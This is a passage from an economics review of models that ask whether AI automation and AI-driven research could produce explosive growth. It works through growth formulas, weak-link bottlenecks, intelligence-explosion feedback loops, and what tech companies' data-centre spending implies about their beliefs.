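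If engineers keep improving the machines, *A* rises and growth accelerates. Starting from 0.33, improvements of 5 percent a year would bring *A* to 1 in about 23 years, and improvements of 20 percent a year would take six. Trammell and Korinek add that the machines can be expensive at first, because ordinary technical progress raises wages, and a machine that can do all work at a fixed cost will eventually cost less than human workers. They conclude that rapid growth will probably come at some point, but their argument doesn't establish when.

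### Land, energy and materials

A resource in fixed supply, such as land, brings back diminishing returns. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which machines can do all the work and land earns 5 percent of income. Saving alone can no longer sustain growth, but technical progress raises growth much more than it does today. TFP growth of 1 percent a year eventually produces output growth of 1.5 percent a year if capital earns a third of income, and 20 percent if capital earns 95 percent.

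"Eventually" can mean decades, though. If the economy starts with an output of 0.33 per unit of capital and the same saving and depreciation rates as before, growth begins at about 4 percent a year and takes nearly 60 years to reach 8 percent (calculated from their equation). Explosive growth within a decade or two therefore requires machines that are productive from the start or improve quickly.

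Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will impose a hard limit soon. Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* is more sceptical. It quotes the historian Ian Morris, who argues that the resources now in use couldn't support 30 times today's GDP. The world economy would reach that size in about a century if it grew 3.5 percent a year, but in 13 years if it grew 30 percent a year. The resources may exist, but faster growth would leave people much less time to find substitutes and build mines and power plants.

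### The early case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed these arguments in 2023. Their central point is that AI would let an economy accumulate labour, as it does capital.

That matters most if production has increasing returns, so that doubling the workers and machines more than doubles output, for instance because more people come up with more ideas. A richer economy could build more AI workers even if its population didn't grow, and those workers would make it richer still. Epoch AI notes that even without increasing returns, firms might add AI workers quickly enough to produce explosive growth.

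In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu answered the objection that such fast growth has no precedent. He said that world growth had accelerated before, and that poorer countries had often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. Catch-up growth shows that a country can build factories and cities at that pace. But those countries were copying existing technology, and many had millions of farm workers to move into factories, so their record is weaker evidence of how fast the richest economies could grow.

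### Automation against saving

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates the transition to full automation. It ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assumes that machines can do every task below a limit that grows exponentially. If human tasks have no maximum complexity, machines never do them all. In that scenario, machines automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and output grows by about 2 percent a year.

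If the brain's finite computing power limits how complex human work can be, machines can eventually do all of it. Korinek and Suh assume this takes 20 years in one scenario and five in another, matching the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave for AGI in 2023. In both scenarios, growth settles at 18 percent a year.

Growth accelerates before machines can do every task. As machines take over more tasks, people move into the remaining ones until those have more workers than they need. Some people then return to tasks that machines can also do, at a wage equal to the cost of using a machine. With the simulation's initial capital stock, this happens once machines can do 82 percent of tasks (calculated). From then on the economy behaves like the AK model, even though some tasks still need a person. In the five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years and end up at little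 more than a third of their starting level (calculated).

Most of the extra output comes from saving. If machines could suddenly do everything but the capital stock stayed at its initial level, output would rise by only 31 percent (calculated). Growth reaches 18 percent because *A* is 0.5 and people eventually save 56 percent of output, attracted by a return of 40 percent a year after depreciation. If they saved only 25 percent, the same fully automated economy would grow by 2.5 percent a year, barely faster than in the scenario without AGI. Korinek and Suh call their parameters standard, but people have never had to decide how much to save at a 40 percent return.

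Saving can also help wages recover if AI still can't do some tasks. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves many harder ones. Wages collapse at first, as in the AGI scenarios. By about the ninth year, the economy has accumulated so much capital that workers are scarce relative to it again, and wages start to rise.

### Growth at the speed of compute

Restrepo studies the long run instead of the transition. He assumes that machines could do any kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing food and energy is bottleneck work, while the arts and hospitality are supplementary.

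People cannot remain the only ones who do a bottleneck task, because everything else would keep expanding while that task stood still. Machines therefore end up sharing or taking over all bottleneck work. If all work is of this kind, the result is

output = *A* × (compute + the compute it would take to replace all workers)

The second term is fixed, so output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. No worker can earn more than it would cost to do the same work with compute. Wages are higher on average than before AGI, but they stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but only because people do it more cheaply than machines would.

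Restrepo doesn't estimate how fast output would grow. The world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29 percent a year, while computers were a small part of the economy. Output growth at that rate would be close to explosive, but if most production ran on compute, the growth of compute would depend on how much output people invested and how cheaply they could build chips and power plants, as in the AK model.

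His figures also suggest that this long run is far away. He puts current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Matching eight billion brains would take 13 to 23 more doublings (calculated). AI could change the economy well before then, but labour's share of income wouldn't approach zero until computing capacity far exceeded that of all human brains combined.

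### From today's economy to full automation

Epoch AI's GATE model, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, starts with today's economy, and investment determines how fast automation proceeds. Spending on AI pays for more chips, better chips and better algorithms, which let AI do more tasks and add digital workers. In the model, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, while growth above 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of them.

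In their June 2025 update on GATE, Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho found those results too aggressive and added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

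Potlogea and Ho don't trust the dates GATE produces. The default version predicted growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely. It also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. The total commitment for OpenAI's Stargate project was $500 billion. When the model includes investors' doubts and limits on how much value developers can capture, it still implies that the world should invest about 15 percent of its output. Potlogea and Ho cannot fully explain the difference. Investors may be missing an enormous opportunity, or they may see obstacles that GATE leaves out, such as the difficulty of automating physical work.

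RAND's model gives much slower growth. Sytsma compares two futures from 2025 to 2045, one in which AI only assists people and one in which autonomous agents can replace workers and researchers and copy themselves. He simulates both many times, varying the uncertain inputs. Agents add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth compared with assistive AI, and by 2045 the economy with agents is about 3.6 times as large.

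A few extreme runs raise those averages, including some in which agents make the economy at least thousands of times larger. In the median case, agents add 2.6 percentage points to annual growth, which makes the economy only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years (calculated). The model's assumptions give agents an advantage, because growth with assistive AI depends on the size of the human population. Even so, assistive AI does better in about 2 percent of runs, when agents are inefficient and have little compute.

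The results depend most on how many agents a given amount of compute can support and how much the economy invests in compute. These two quantities correspond closely to *A* and *s* in the AK formula. Sytsma treats the gain from agents as an upper bound because the model assumes that developers have made the agents safe and that firms can deploy them without major transition costs.

### Weak links

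Economists who doubt these results mostly accept the mathematics but expect people to remain necessary for some tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks weak links, because the scarcest task limits total output.

In a simple example, 100 people do ten equally important tasks, with ten people on each, and no task can make up for a shortage of another. Machines then take over three tasks and do unlimited amounts of them for free. The 30 displaced people spread evenly across the other seven tasks, which now have about 14.3 people each. Output rises by 43 percent, and improving the three automated tasks cannot raise it further. In general, if machines take over a share *s* of tasks, output rises to at most 1/(1−*s*) times its old level.

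The ceiling is higher if tasks can partly replace one another. Where σ is the elasticity of substitution, it becomes

highest possible output ÷ old output = (1/(1−*s*))^(1/(1−σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the ceiling is the square of 1/(1−*s*). If displaced workers find nothing else to do, the exponent is only σ/(1−σ). The table shows output as a multiple of its old level:

| Elasticity | 30 percent of tasks free, workers idle | 30 percent free, workers move | 50 percent free, workers idle | 50 percent free, workers move |
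|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 1.35 | 2.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 2.04 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower. They also note that a chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that pays for computers and other information technology has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown.

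With this elasticity, Jones and Tonetti calculate that free and unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by only 18 percent if such work accounts for a third of GDP. But they hold the output of all other tasks fixed, which means that displaced office workers add nothing to output elsewhere. If those workers moved to other jobs and were as productive as the people already there, GDP would rise by 78 percent (calculated).

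How many workers could move into a job depends on which parts of it machines take over. *What will be scarce?* describes work by economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who compare bookkeeping with warehousing. Accounting software took over the simpler parts of bookkeeping, leaving specialized work that fewer people could do. Inventory systems took over the harder parts of warehouse work, which opened the job to more people.

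Weak links limit how large the economy can get, but it can still grow quickly before reaching that limit. GATE includes weak links, with an elasticity of about 0.6. At that elasticity, automating 30 percent of tasks could raise output to about 2.5 times its previous level, equivalent to five years of growth at 20 percent a year (calculated). This helps explain how Epoch AI gets such rapid growth from partial automation.

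The ceiling also rises steeply towards full automation. If machines did 95 percent of tasks for free and everyone could move to the remaining 5 percent, output could rise 72-fold even at an elasticity of 0.3, or about 15 percent a year over 30 years. If the output of the remaining tasks stayed fixed instead, the gain would be only 3.6-fold, and the difference between the two cases grows as automation advances.

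Jones and Tonetti also project growth with a model in which machines gradually take over both production and research. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear.

These dates rest on uncertain measurements of past automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate the share of tasks that machines did in each decade. They find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across private business, but if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, an essay about the paper, points out that the model contains nothing specific to AI and that an economist would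 have recognized its parts ten years ago. The model projects what happens if AI resembles earlier automation, and people who expect AGI soon dispute that it will.

### If people are still a bottleneck, is it AGI?

In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from April 2026, Cunningham replies that AGI has not arrived if the economy still needs people for some tasks. He defines AGI as able to do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot, and treats it simply as extra labour.

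Cunningham's thought experiment starts with 100 million AGI workers, one for each high-end AI chip likely to exist in 2030. They all work in the United States and their number doubles every year, so the effective US workforce roughly doubles each year too. If labour earns two thirds of income and capital is fixed, doubling the workforce multiplies output by 2^(2/3), a rise of 59 percent. Cunningham puts the rise at a third, which understates his own case. Investment then adds the equipment these workers need, and output soon doubles every year.

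The weakest step is converting chips to workers. An H100, the chip he uses as his unit, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is the bottom of Restrepo's range for a human brain. At the top of the range, each worker would need a thousand chips, so 100 million chips would equal only 100,000 workers. There also wouldn't be a robot for every chip, so most of these workers could do only cognitive work for some time.

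If machines could do all cognitive tasks but not all physical ones, physical tasks would be the weak links. Cunningham's definition of AGI excludes this case, but Trammell and Korinek's includes it because it covers only cognitive tasks. Jones and Tonetti agree with Cunningham that growth explodes once machines can do everything. They disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate, which no definition of AGI can settle.

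### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to grow explosively, and they show that this can produce explosive economic growth in a slightly modified Solow model. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll bets money on slower growth.

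If each of the five had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be only 17 percent. The true chance could be considerably higher because they are not independent. AI that can run a factory without people can probably do a lot of research too.

New technologies usually take decades to spread, but Cunningham argues that slow adoption matters less when the potential gains grow quickly. If potential output doubles every year, it is 32 times its original level after five years. Closing 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output in a year, which corresponds to a half-life of 20 years, would then add more output than the whole original economy produced. He also expects firms to find ways around regulations that cost them so much. His argument assumes that AI can already do all the work. If reaching that point takes 20 years, as in one of Korinek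 and Suh's scenarios, most of the acceleration could come after the period Moll and Imas consider.

Real GDP growth weights each product's growth by its share of spending, so fast growth depends on continued high spending on what machines produce. As automated goods get cheaper, people may spend more of their money on things that machines can't provide, such as care from another person or scarce land, which would slow measured growth. If automated output grows by 30 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent, total output grows by about 24 percent when automated goods make up 80 percent of spending, but by only about 7 percent when they make up 20 percent.

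Cunningham replies that for 200 years people have been replacing human services with machine-made goods, such as local musicians with recordings. He adds that a preference for human services changes who earns the income, while the output of everything else keeps doubling. He is right about the quantities produced, but he doesn't answer the point about spending shares. Trammell and Korinek offer a better reply. GDP includes investment, and if machines can build machines without people, the capital stock can grow rapidly even while consumer services still need human workers. In one special case, capital growth of 20 percent a year raises consumption by about 7 percent a year, if capital accounts for a third of the value of consumer goods. This would still require people to keep investing heavily in machines.

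In these growth models, even if wages collapse and workers can't buy what the machines make, there is no shortage of demand, because the owners of the machines spend their income or invest it in more machines. Trammell and Korinek also show that, under common assumptions about how people value future consumption, saving wouldn't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating as long as *A* keeps rising. But these models assume that firms invest everything people save. In a real economy, firms that expect few customers may stop investing, and investors have so far been willing to invest far less than the amount that is optimal in GATE.

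The calculations above assume that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy a lot of value. An isolated attack lowers the level of output without necessarily changing its growth rate. An economy growing by 20 percent a year would recover from a 10 percent loss in about seven months. To hold growth down to 10 percent, attacks would have to destroy a further 8 percent of output every year. They could do more damage indirectly, by making firms afraid to let AI run important systems.

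Trammell and Korinek dispute that explosive growth requires AI to automate research and speed up technological progress, since automating production alone can raise growth dramatically. The AK formula shows when they are right. With *A* at 1, the economy grows by 20 percent a year without any new inventions. With *A* at 0.33, machines must first become roughly three times as productive for their cost, and double-digit growth within 15 years depends on how quickly human or artificial researchers can achieve that.

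## Growth models in which AI does the research

A few years of fast AI progress would raise long-run growth only if technology kept improving faster afterwards. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that it would. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design even better machines, which would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion". In the growth models economists have since built around his idea, the outcome depends on whether better machines speed up research more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

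### The idea-production equation

Charles Jones published the standard equation in 1995, and economists call the models based on it semi-endogenous growth theory. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to AI. In terms of growth rates, it is

growth rate of technology = *δ* × effort^*λ* ÷ technology^*β*

The first parameter, *λ*, is the return to research effort. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The second, *β*, is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, the same number of researchers achieves half the growth rate once technology has doubled. The constant *δ* only sets the scale.

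With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows toward zero. Steady growth requires research effort to keep growing, and technology then grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as effort. Economists can therefore estimate this ratio, the return to research, by dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research effort.

The return to research differs widely between fields. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown by about 3.1 percent a year and TFP by about 1 percent, for a return of 0.32. In computer chips, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that density grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent, for a return of about 5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the return for AI software at about 1. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, meaning that developers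 need a third as much computing to train an equally capable model. Research staff and computing for experiments have also roughly tripled each year.

### When AI supplies the effort

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to technology. The growth rate is then proportional to technology^(*λ* − *β*). If the return to research is above 1, each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, so progress speeds up by itself, whereas if the return is below 1, progress slows.

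The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take if *λ* is 1 and the first takes a year (calculated):

| Return to research | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 16 days |
| 1.25 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 16 years | 512 years |

The estimate for AI software is almost exactly on the boundary, and it is too rough to show which side is right. Cunningham and colleagues cite other estimates that algorithms for the largest models become 2.5 to 10 times as efficient each year. With the same growth in effort, the return would be between 0.8 and 2.1 (calculated).

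The estimated return of 1 is also for people and computing together. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models, according to one cited study. If AI replaced every researcher but the computing for experiments stayed fixed, the loop would be only about a third as strong as the table assumes. That would be well below the boundary, unless better algorithms also reduced the computing that experiments need. Experiments use a lot of computing. In 2024, only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing went to the final training runs of its models.

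In the first row of the table, the tenth doubling takes 16 days and later ones take hours. Ord also objects that developers need time to train and test a new model before it can help with the next, and he calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He shows that technology can reach infinity at a finite date (a singularity) only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

Progress could still be very fast without a singularity. If each generation took six months and the efficiency gain doubled each time, from twofold to fourfold to eightfold, software would be about 33,000 times as efficient after five generations, or two and a half years. Ord also points out that these models treat progress as cheaper AI labour. They leave out AI becoming more intelligent, so they may understate what the loop could do.

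### Adding the loops together

AI research could improve more than just software. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model was an early formal model of AI speeding up its own development. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to the whole economy. It uses "explosive" to mean growth that keeps accelerating, rather than growth above 30 percent a year.

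In the model, AI can do some of the tasks in every sector, and an increase in AI labour leads to further increases in several ways. More efficient software lets each chip do more work, and better chips do more work for the same money. Improvements in general technology and AI's production of goods and services both make the economy richer, which allows it to buy more chips. Growth accelerates if these effects together add more AI labour than the initial increase.

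The following table applies a simplified version of their condition to the returns above (calculated). It shows how much AI labour each loop would eventually add for every 1 percent increase if AI did all the tasks in that sector.

| Sector | Return to research | AI labour added, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | | 1.0 |
| General research | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Chip research | 5.1 | 5.1 |
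| AI software research | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All together | | 7.6 |

The figure for general research is above 0.32 because better technology also attracts investment in machines and buildings. If AI does only a share *f* of the tasks in each sector, each effect shrinks in proportion. Growth then accelerates when

*f* × 7.6 > 1

or when AI does more than about 13 percent of tasks. This matches the threshold that Davidson and colleagues report in a column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. They also find that automating 8 percent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

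The effect of fully automating a single sector varies widely by sector. General research alone contributes 0.5, so growth would not accelerate. Production alone contributes 1.0, which gives the steady growth of the AK model. In chip research, automating a fifth of the tasks would be enough to accelerate growth. Fully automating software research is also on the boundary between steady and accelerating growth, but if AI also did 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector, the total would rise to 1.33. Davidson and colleagues simulate that combination and get a singularity within six years.

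AI comes close to the 13 percent threshold in Anthropic's substantial scenario, where it handles 12 percent of all labour tasks by 2030. But crossing the threshold would not by itself bring fast growth. Davidson and colleagues note that output may take many decades to take off if the loops are only slightly stronger than necessary.

Two thirds of the total also comes from chips, and depends on the assumption that chip research stays as productive as it was during decades of rapid miniaturization. If the return to chip research fell to 1, the same as for AI software, the threshold would be 28 percent (calculated).

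### Bottlenecks in research

The 13 percent result depends even more on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. At that value, AI can keep raising output by doing more of the same few tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, the weak-link formula implies that unlimited free AI labour in 13 percent of tasks would raise output by at most 32 percent, and growth would then stop accelerating.

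Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to offset them. This condition is much harder to meet than reaching 13 percent once, because automation has to continue at a fast pace, and their model doesn't establish that it will.

Research may also be hard to divide among very many AI workers. The standard equation keeps *λ* constant, so going from a million researchers to two million speeds up progress by the same proportion as going from ten to twenty. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because researchers need separate useful tasks that they can do at the same time and whose results they can then combine. It still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but probably later.

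### Is the software loop already self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how strong the software loop is today, when people still do much of the work. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In their calibration, tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises a new model's score by about 7 points (calculated). Because the return to research is about 1, a 7-point gain would have to triple research effort for progress to sustain itself without more staff or chips. Each point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

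They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since companies began using AI agents to write code. At that rate, 7 points nearly double research effort instead of tripling it, so the loop speeds up progress but can't yet keep it accelerating. They also find that the gain per point has been rising.

The 9 percent estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much faster AI makes them, which vary widely. Technical workers in one survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times for one model. The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, the highest estimate, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point. That is below the 9 percent estimate, so the loop would already be self-sustaining (calculated). But research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues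 assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Why Anthropic's model finds so little

The model behind Anthropic's scenarios uses the same idea-production equation, and Anton Korinek worked on both that model and the explosive-growth paper. Yet by 2030 in Anthropic's model, AI-enabled research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.07 percent in the modest scenario, 0.20 percent in the substantial one and 0.61 percent in the extreme one. This adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity in all three.

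Korinek and colleagues assume that the economy spends the same share of GDP on research with or without AI, about 4 percent in 2030. AI therefore increases research only by making the economy richer. In the extreme scenario, GDP and the research budget both end up 32 percent higher. If the budget stayed that much higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger, but this would take decades.

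The result would be very different if AI could multiply research effort directly. The table shows the stock of ideas after a sudden and permanent increase in effort, as a multiple of its level without AI, calculated from their equation and parameters. Output per worker eventually rises in the same proportion.

| Research effort | After 3 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.27 |
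| 10 times | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 |

A tenfold increase in useful research would add about as much to the economy within three years as everything else in the extreme scenario combined. Korinek and colleagues don't expect such an increase by 2030 because research also depends on physical tasks, such as running laboratories, which AI doesn't do in their model. If AI did half of all research tasks for free and the elasticity of substitution between tasks was 0.5, research effort would rise two- to fourfold, depending on whether the displaced researchers could move to the remaining tasks. The stock of ideas would then be 4 to 13 percent larger after three years (calculated). This effect is still large, so the very small effect in the Anthropic model is due in large part to the fixed research budget.

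Even a hundredfold increase in research effort raises only the level of technology in the long run, not its growth rate. Permanently faster growth requires effort to keep growing, which depends on the software and chip loops, where better AI produces more AI researchers. These two loops account for about 80 percent of the total feedback in the earlier table. The Anthropic model leaves them out and takes AI's progress as given, including any progress from AI research.

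The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. Davidson and colleagues ask under what conditions growth would feed on itself, with no fixed date, while Korinek and colleagues ask how much extra research a richer economy would do by 2030. Korinek and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound and note that their model can't produce explosive growth. Their figure of less than 1 percent isn't evidence that AI research can't transform the economy, and the six-year simulation isn't a forecast.

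### From faster research to more output

AI research could also accelerate without much effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones useful in most jobs. A computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI can practise such tasks and improve at them. It is much harder to check whether a business strategy or lesson plan was good, and data on such work may be scarce. The software loop needs only the narrow abilities, so it could run for some time while AI's usefulness elsewhere improved slowly.

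The acceleration might also stop early. If software already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. And if AI improves only one of two necessary steps in training a model, the other step soon takes up nearly all the computing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

Once AI has broadly useful abilities, companies still need enough chips, data centres and power to run it at scale. New technologies outside AI can also take years to reach the market, because people have to test them in the physical world. Benjamin Jones (2025) models how much AI could speed up research in fields from software design to cancer treatment. The speedup depends on the share of research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.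 Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them for clinical trials and approval. AI that did everything else instantly would only shorten the total to six years.

A more efficient algorithm adds nothing to GDP until an AI company sells something that uses it, and a business that buys the improved AI may need to reorganize its work before it produces more. Spending on data centres counts towards GDP straight away, so faster AI research could raise investment well before it raises output in the rest of the economy.

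## What investment and asset prices imply

Companies have to order chips and data centres before they know how much AI will add to output, and investors who lend to a government for 30 years have to guess how rich people will be by then. Economists can work backwards from such decisions to the growth that would justify them, a method called revealed preference. Unlike people who build growth models, these companies and investors lose money if they are wrong. But the method measures only their beliefs, and the result depends on what economists assume about the profits companies and investors require and the risks they will take.

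### Five companies' spending

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, apply the method to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which do most of the building. Their capital expenditure was flat in 2022 and 2023 and then took off:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, billion dollars | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
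| As a percentage of US GDP | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| As a percentage of US private fixed investment | 3.3 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 13.7 | 19.2 |

The 2026 figure dates from the first half of the year and comes mostly from the companies' own guidance. None of them had given guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's figure from contracts, leases and planned capacity. The Richmond Fed reports a lower expected total of at least $650 billion for big technology firms in 2026.

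These totals include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and the percentages compare worldwide spending with the American economy. The totals also leave out smaller builders such as xAI and CoreWeave, which together spent about $41 billion in 2025. Building data centres already added roughly one percentage point to measured US growth in 2025, according to estimates that the BIS cites, but companies build them for what they will earn later.

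### From spending to a jump in productivity

Wachter and Wachter assume that companies invest until the last data centre just breaks even. In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. They treat the AI boom as a single jump in productivity before 2024 and calculate how large that jump must have been to justify $2,452 billion of spending from 2024 to 2027.

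They assume that AI equipment loses 25 percent of its value each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what had worn out, the companies owned $620 billion of capital. After a 2.69-fold jump in productivity, they would want $1,667 billion. Over four years they would have to replace the first year's wear on the old stock, enlarge the stock, and then replace three years' wear on the larger one:

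155 + 1,047 + 1,250 = 2,452

With a smaller jump, some of the data centres would lose money.

The model requires capital to return 15 percent a year on top of the 25 percent lost to wear, so each dollar of capital must earn its owners 40 cents a year. Owners receive one third of the AI sector's output, so each dollar of capital corresponds to $1.20 of output a year. The extra $1,047 billion of capital therefore implies about $1.26 trillion of extra output a year, or 5 percent of the model's GDP (calculated).

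The one-third share is standard for a whole economy but questionable for data centres, which employ few people. If owners received two thirds, the same spending would break even with half as much extra output, and AI would add about 2.6 percent to GDP (calculated).

### Three scenarios for 2030

Wachter and Wachter give a further jump of the same size a 50 percent chance in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50 percent because it expresses the greatest uncertainty, and didn't estimate it from data.

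| | Moderate | Transformative | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further jumps | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability in the model, percent | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| AI-sector productivity, multiple of its level before the boom | 2.7 | 7.2 | 19.5 |
| AI sector's share of output, percent | 8.0 | 19.0 | 38.7 |
| GDP gain from AI, percent | 5.4 | 19.7 | 58.2 |
| AI's contribution to growth, 2024–2030, percentage points a year | 0.8 | 2.8 | 8.3 |

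This is one of the few published estimates of how much of an economy's output AI might produce. Weighted by the model's probabilities, AI's share of output averages 21 percent and the GDP gain averages 26 percent (calculated).

The paper's introduction puts the gain in the singularity scenario at about 40 percentage points, but its abstract, results table and conclusion all put it at 58. The table's figures support 58. Before the boom, the rest of the economy produced $96.90 of every $100 of output, and the model holds that amount fixed. If AI later makes up 38.7 percent of output, that $96.90 is the other 61.3 percent, so total output is $158, a gain of 58 percent. The 40 may be left over from different assumptions. An appendix variant in which equipment wears out more slowly would give a gain of 39 percent (calculated).

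Holding the rest of the economy fixed makes AI's share look larger. With the 19 percent of ordinary growth that Wachter and Wachter expect over these seven years, the range would be 7 to 35 percent instead of 8 to 39 (calculated). The date is also optimistic, because the table assumes that companies have finished building. In the paper's more realistic investment paths, they close only a third of the gap each year, so a jump in 2030 would take several more years to have its full effect.

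Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the moderate scenario is on the order of the 1990s IT boom in annual terms. About a third of the gain comes from extra capital, which leaves roughly half a percentage point a year of TFP growth (calculated). That is several times Acemoglu's estimate but slightly below the 0.68 points that Aghion and Bunel estimated from tasks instead of spending.

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use stock market data. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 index of large US companies were about 1 percent of share prices. If investors require a return of 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. A 4 percent yearly chance of another 2.7-fold jump would produce that growth on average. The expected addition to GDP from AI by 2050 would then be 30 percent in the moderate scenario and 231 percent in the singularity scenario.

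This is the weakest step in the paper. It attributes all the expected dividend growth to jumps in AI, and it ignores share buybacks, through which companies also return money to shareholders. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) suggests another reason why share prices may be a poor guide. In its model, a singularity makes the economy richer but cuts ordinary households' share of consumption, and AI stocks gain most when this happens. People may therefore pay more for AI stocks as insurance against being left behind, even if they don't expect especially high average growth.

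### If the companies are wrong

Managers would have to expect the 2.7-fold jump for their spending to make sense. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* considers the spending a good measure of the firms' beliefs, but notes that the growth results require further assumptions, for instance about market power.

Suppose the companies are mistaken, and the true jump justifies only half the capital they will have by the end of 2027. Productivity would then have risen 1.34-fold, and the gain in the moderate scenario would fall from 5 percent of GDP to about 1 percent. In the singularity scenario, the gain would fall from 58 percent to about 4 percent, because the jump happens three times and the error compounds (calculated).

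The starting point matters for the same reason. In the model, the AI sector is 3.1 percent of the economy in 2022, whereas Korinek and McKelvey estimate 0.8 percent for 2025. If only half of the 2022 spending was for AI, the jump needed to justify the later spending rises to 4.4-fold. The moderate gain stays at about 5 percent, but the singularity gain rises to roughly 130 percent (calculated). The spending data therefore constrain the moderate estimate somewhat, but the singularity estimate very little.

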